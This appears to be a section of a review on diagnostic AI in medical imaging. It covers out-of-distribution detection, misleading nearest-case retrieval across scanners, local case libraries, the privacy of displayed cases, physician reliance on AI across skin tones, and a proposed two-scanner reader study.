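Tests of how well a system detects unfamiliar medical images vary in how much those images differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) distinguishes near shifts, such as a disease left out of training, from far shifts, such as a different type of scan. A good score on far shifts is of little use to a clinic, because people are unlikely to submit a chest X-ray to a mole classifier.

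In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on more than 14,700 microscope slides from five sources. Their method, ZIO, compares a new slide with one prototype per diagnosis instead of with individual cases. Each prototype is the average of two embeddings, one of a single example slide and one of a written description, such as "lung adenocarcinoma". ZIO flags any new slide that isn't similar enough to at least one prototype. It outperformed 40 existing methods that used the same embeddings. The written description may help because, unlike an example slide, it doesn't depend on a particular stain or scanner.

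Kahya and colleagues also note that many earlier pathology tests were easy, such as telling prostate cancer from healthy colon, and that earlier detectors did not work well on slides from other hospitals. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms at one hospital could give far more at another.

Few prototype models check for unfamiliar images. Of the 101 core studies in the survey by Le and colleagues, only four describe models that detect or reject unknown inputs, and only one of those four models also explains its predictions by showing image regions. Nearly all the models (98 of 101) store each prototype as a fixed point, with no measure of how much the disease varies around it. A distance from the prototype that is normal for melanomas, which vary widely, might be a warning sign for a more uniform disease.

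### When the image is close to the wrong cases

A distance warning can't help if the image lies close to cases of another disease. In the earlier scanner example, a different diagnosis added 1 to the squared distance between two slides, and a different scanner added 4. Suppose ordinary differences between patients add 1, and the threshold for a warning is 3. The patient's slide is malignant and comes from scanner B.

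| Library | Nearest cases | Squared distance | Warning? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slides from scanner A | Malignant, scanner A | 4 + 1 = 5 | Yes | Right |
| Malignant slides from A, benign slides from B | Benign, scanner B | 1 + 1 = 2 | No | Wrong |

The software warns the reader when the vote is right but not when it is wrong. In the second row, the neighbours' labels don't reveal the problem either, because all 20 are benign.

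A patient's nearest cases can be misleading even without a change of scanner. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) shows a chest X-ray of a collapsed lung whose five nearest neighbours, all taken from the same angle, have no collapsed lung. The paper calls an X-ray with a finding "discordant" if, on average, it is more similar to its five nearest X-rays without the finding than to its five nearest with it. Simple classifiers missed the finding in 30.1% of discordant X-rays and 16.5% of the others.

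Discordance is common when the finding is rare, since a larger group is more likely to contain a close match by chance. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues searched all the available X-rays, 73–93% of those with a finding were discordant, depending on the network. When they searched equal numbers with and without the finding, this fell to 28–46%. A display that compares diagnoses could also draw equal numbers of cases for each diagnosis before it searches. That would remove the advantage of the larger group, but an embedding that places many diseased patients among healthy ones would still produce misleading matches.

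Showing the nearest cases from other classes can expose some errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and then gave it an 8, which it labelled a 3. The nearest 3s didn't look much like the 8, and the nearest 2s were closer to it. That conflict gives the reader a reason to doubt the label. In the scanner example, however, the benign cases are the closest, so the same display would support the wrong label.

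### What to show when the software flags an image

The safest response to a flagged image is to withhold both the label and the cases and refer the patient to a specialist. But many flagged images are false alarms, and the label would often have been right, so a physician much less accurate than the classifier would lose useful help.

The software could instead show the cases with a warning. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features* (Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, 2018), the dermatology comparison described earlier, suggests that readers might not need one, because cases that look nothing like the patient's image would be warning enough. The experiment by Xu and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because the quality of the similar images made no significant difference to how people used them.

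Printing the similarity score beside each case probably wouldn't help much. In the datasets that Tschandl and colleagues used, images had an average cosine similarity of 0.667 with images of the same diagnosis and 0.601 with images of other diagnoses. Few physicians could interpret a difference that small. A warning such as "Further from the library than 97% of ordinary photographs" would be easier to understand. None of the reader studies described so far tested such a warning, so its effect on clinicians' decisions is unknown.

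### What local cases can repair

A hospital can add its own cases to the library without retraining the network, by computing their embeddings once and storing them with confirmed diagnoses. In the scanner example, adding 20 malignant slides from scanner B would change the vote to "malignant", because those slides would be closer to the patient's slide than the benign ones. New cases can also add a disease that the library lacked.

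The choice of new cases matters, though. Suppose every slide in the library comes from scanner A, and a clinic adds 20 slides from scanner B. Most of the clinic's patients have harmless conditions, and all 20 slides are benign. The library now matches the second row of the table. A malignant slide from scanner B that got the right label and a warning before the update now gets the wrong label and no warning. A hospital should add cases of every important diagnosis from the new equipment, then reset the threshold and test the system again.

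Adding cases to the library can't restore information that the embedding lacks. If a network gives an X-ray almost the same embedding with or without a small nodule, 1,000 new local X-rays of each kind will all be about equally far from the query. Updating the library also doesn't change the label if a separate classifier chooses it. If that classifier labels a melanoma as a nevus, the display will show local nevi, which may look more convincing than the old ones.

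Tschandl and colleagues tested how much a local library can help. They used 888 images from a teaching atlas, 2,750 from a public competition and 16,691 from a skin cancer clinic. The clinic's images covered eight diagnoses and the other two sets covered three. The researchers trained a network on one set, tested it on another, and varied the library from which it retrieved 32 cases. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct diagnosis makes up more of the retrieved cases.

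| Network trained on | New images from | Original library | Local library | Local library and retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Competition | 0.444 | 0.582 | 0.734 |
| Atlas | Clinic | 0.177 | 0.368 | 0.568 |
| Competition | Atlas | 0.512 | 0.604 | 0.775 |
| Competition | Clinic | 0.200 | 0.403 | 0.568 |
| Clinic | Atlas | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.775 |
| Clinic | Competition | 0.528 | 0.688 | 0.734 |

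Switching to a local library improved the score every time, and retraining the network as well always improved it further. Switching the library alone produced between 8% and 78% of the total improvement, and about half in three of the six comparisons. The smallest gain came from replacing more than 10,000 clinic images with fewer than 600 atlas images, so a small local library may improve little on a large and varied one.

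These networks are old, and newer embeddings may transfer better between hospitals. The researchers also replaced the whole library each time, whereas a hospital would probably add its cases to the existing one. The system would then choose which cases to display from the old and new ones together.

### Privacy of the displayed cases

Unlike a classifier used alone, a case-based display shows one patient's images to another patient's doctor. A photograph may include a tattoo or part of a face, and an X-ray may have a name printed in the corner. Even with these removed, the search itself can identify people. Someone who has a photograph of a particular person's mole could submit it as a query. A distance of almost zero to a stored image would suggest that the person is in the library, and the display would then reveal the diagnosis. In some systems, a different image of the same person may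 be enough. The brain MRI search described earlier matches different scans of the same person almost perfectly.

Keeping the library inside the hospital limits who can run such searches. It may also be easier than retraining because, as Tschandl and colleagues point out, data-protection rules can prevent developers from using a hospital's images for training. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete that patient's images from the library at once, whereas removing their influence from a network trained on them is much harder.

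Prototype models have an advantage here because a hospital could ask permission for each of the few images they display. Some research groups train models across hospitals by exchanging prototypes as lists of numbers instead of patient images. Le and colleagues warn that these numbers may still reveal patient information. They recommend testing whether an attacker could use them to reconstruct an image or find out whether a particular patient's data was used in training. The three such studies in their survey don't use the prototypes to explain predictions, so it remains an open question how to share prototypes doctors can look at without revealing patients' identities.

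### What physicians do when patients differ

An AI can be equally accurate for two groups of patients and still help one group more. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians to diagnose photographs of 46 skin diseases. The physicians named up to three diseases, then saw the AI's suggestion but no similar cases. For some, the suggestions came from a real classifier that was right 47% of the time. For others, the researchers simulated a better classifier by correcting some of the real one's errors, so that it was right 84% of the time.

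Without AI, the primary care physicians' first diagnosis was three percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The less accurate AI raised their accuracy overall but widened this gap by five points, even though the AI was about as accurate on dark skin (58%) as on light skin (56%) for the eight main diseases. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the primary care physicians knew less about which diseases they could rule out on dark skin, so they were less able to judge the AI's suggestions.

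Similar cases might help with that if the display showed the suggested disease on dark skin, as it did in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The gap for lay people shrank from 3.3 points without AI to 1.7 points with it, but those figures combine all four displays, so they don't show whether the similar images helped.

The physicians in the 2024 study also adjusted to the AI's accuracy. Nobody told them how accurate it was, but they saw the correct diagnosis after each photograph. On the 236 photographs where both versions made the same suggestion, primary care physicians changed their list of diagnoses 54% of the time with the less accurate version and 61% with the more accurate one. Dermatologists did so 40% and 47% of the time. In a clinic, the correct diagnosis may arrive weeks later or never, so if a new scanner makes the AI less accurate, physicians may go on trusting it as much as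 before.

Wrong AI suggestions replaced a correct diagnosis less than 2% of the time. But when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, primary care physicians put the AI's wrong suggestion first 14% of the time, and dermatologists did so 10% of the time. A study of physicians under distribution shift should count these two kinds of switches separately.

### A reader study with two scanners

None of the reader studies described so far compared scanners or hospitals while showing readers similar cases. Pathology would be a good place to start, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on two machines, which changes the scanner but keeps the patient, disease and stain the same.

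The researchers would build the library from scanner A and run the system on both scans of each slide. They would randomly assign pathologists to see either the label alone or the label with similar cases, much as Xu and colleagues assigned people to different displays. Each pathologist would read some slides from each scanner, but never the same slide twice, and would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. The most informative slides would be those the AI labels correctly from one scan and wrongly from the other.

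The study should report acceptance and rejection rates separately for each scanner, along with how many of the retrieved cases change and how many have the patient's diagnosis. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether pathologists did worse because the retrieved cases were worse or because the pathologists used them differently. The layout also has to stay the same throughout. When Groh and colleagues reversed the order of three buttons, the rate at which physicians made the AI's suggestion their first diagnosis changed by nine percentage points.

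Such a study would need about 1,360 readings of wrong labels, or 340 for each combination of scanner and display, to detect a 15-point difference between scanners in how much showing similar cases changes the rate at which pathologists reject wrong labels. That is twice as many per group as it would take to detect an equally large effect of marked regions. If the AI were wrong on one slide in six and each pathologist read 60 slides, the study would need about 136 pathologists. Including more slides that the AI gets wrong would reduce that number, but it might make the pathologists more suspicious than they would be at work.

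A third group could see the same cases with a distance warning, and a fourth could see cases from a library updated with slides from scanner B. The fourth group's results would show whether updating the library improves pathologists' decisions as well as retrieval scores.
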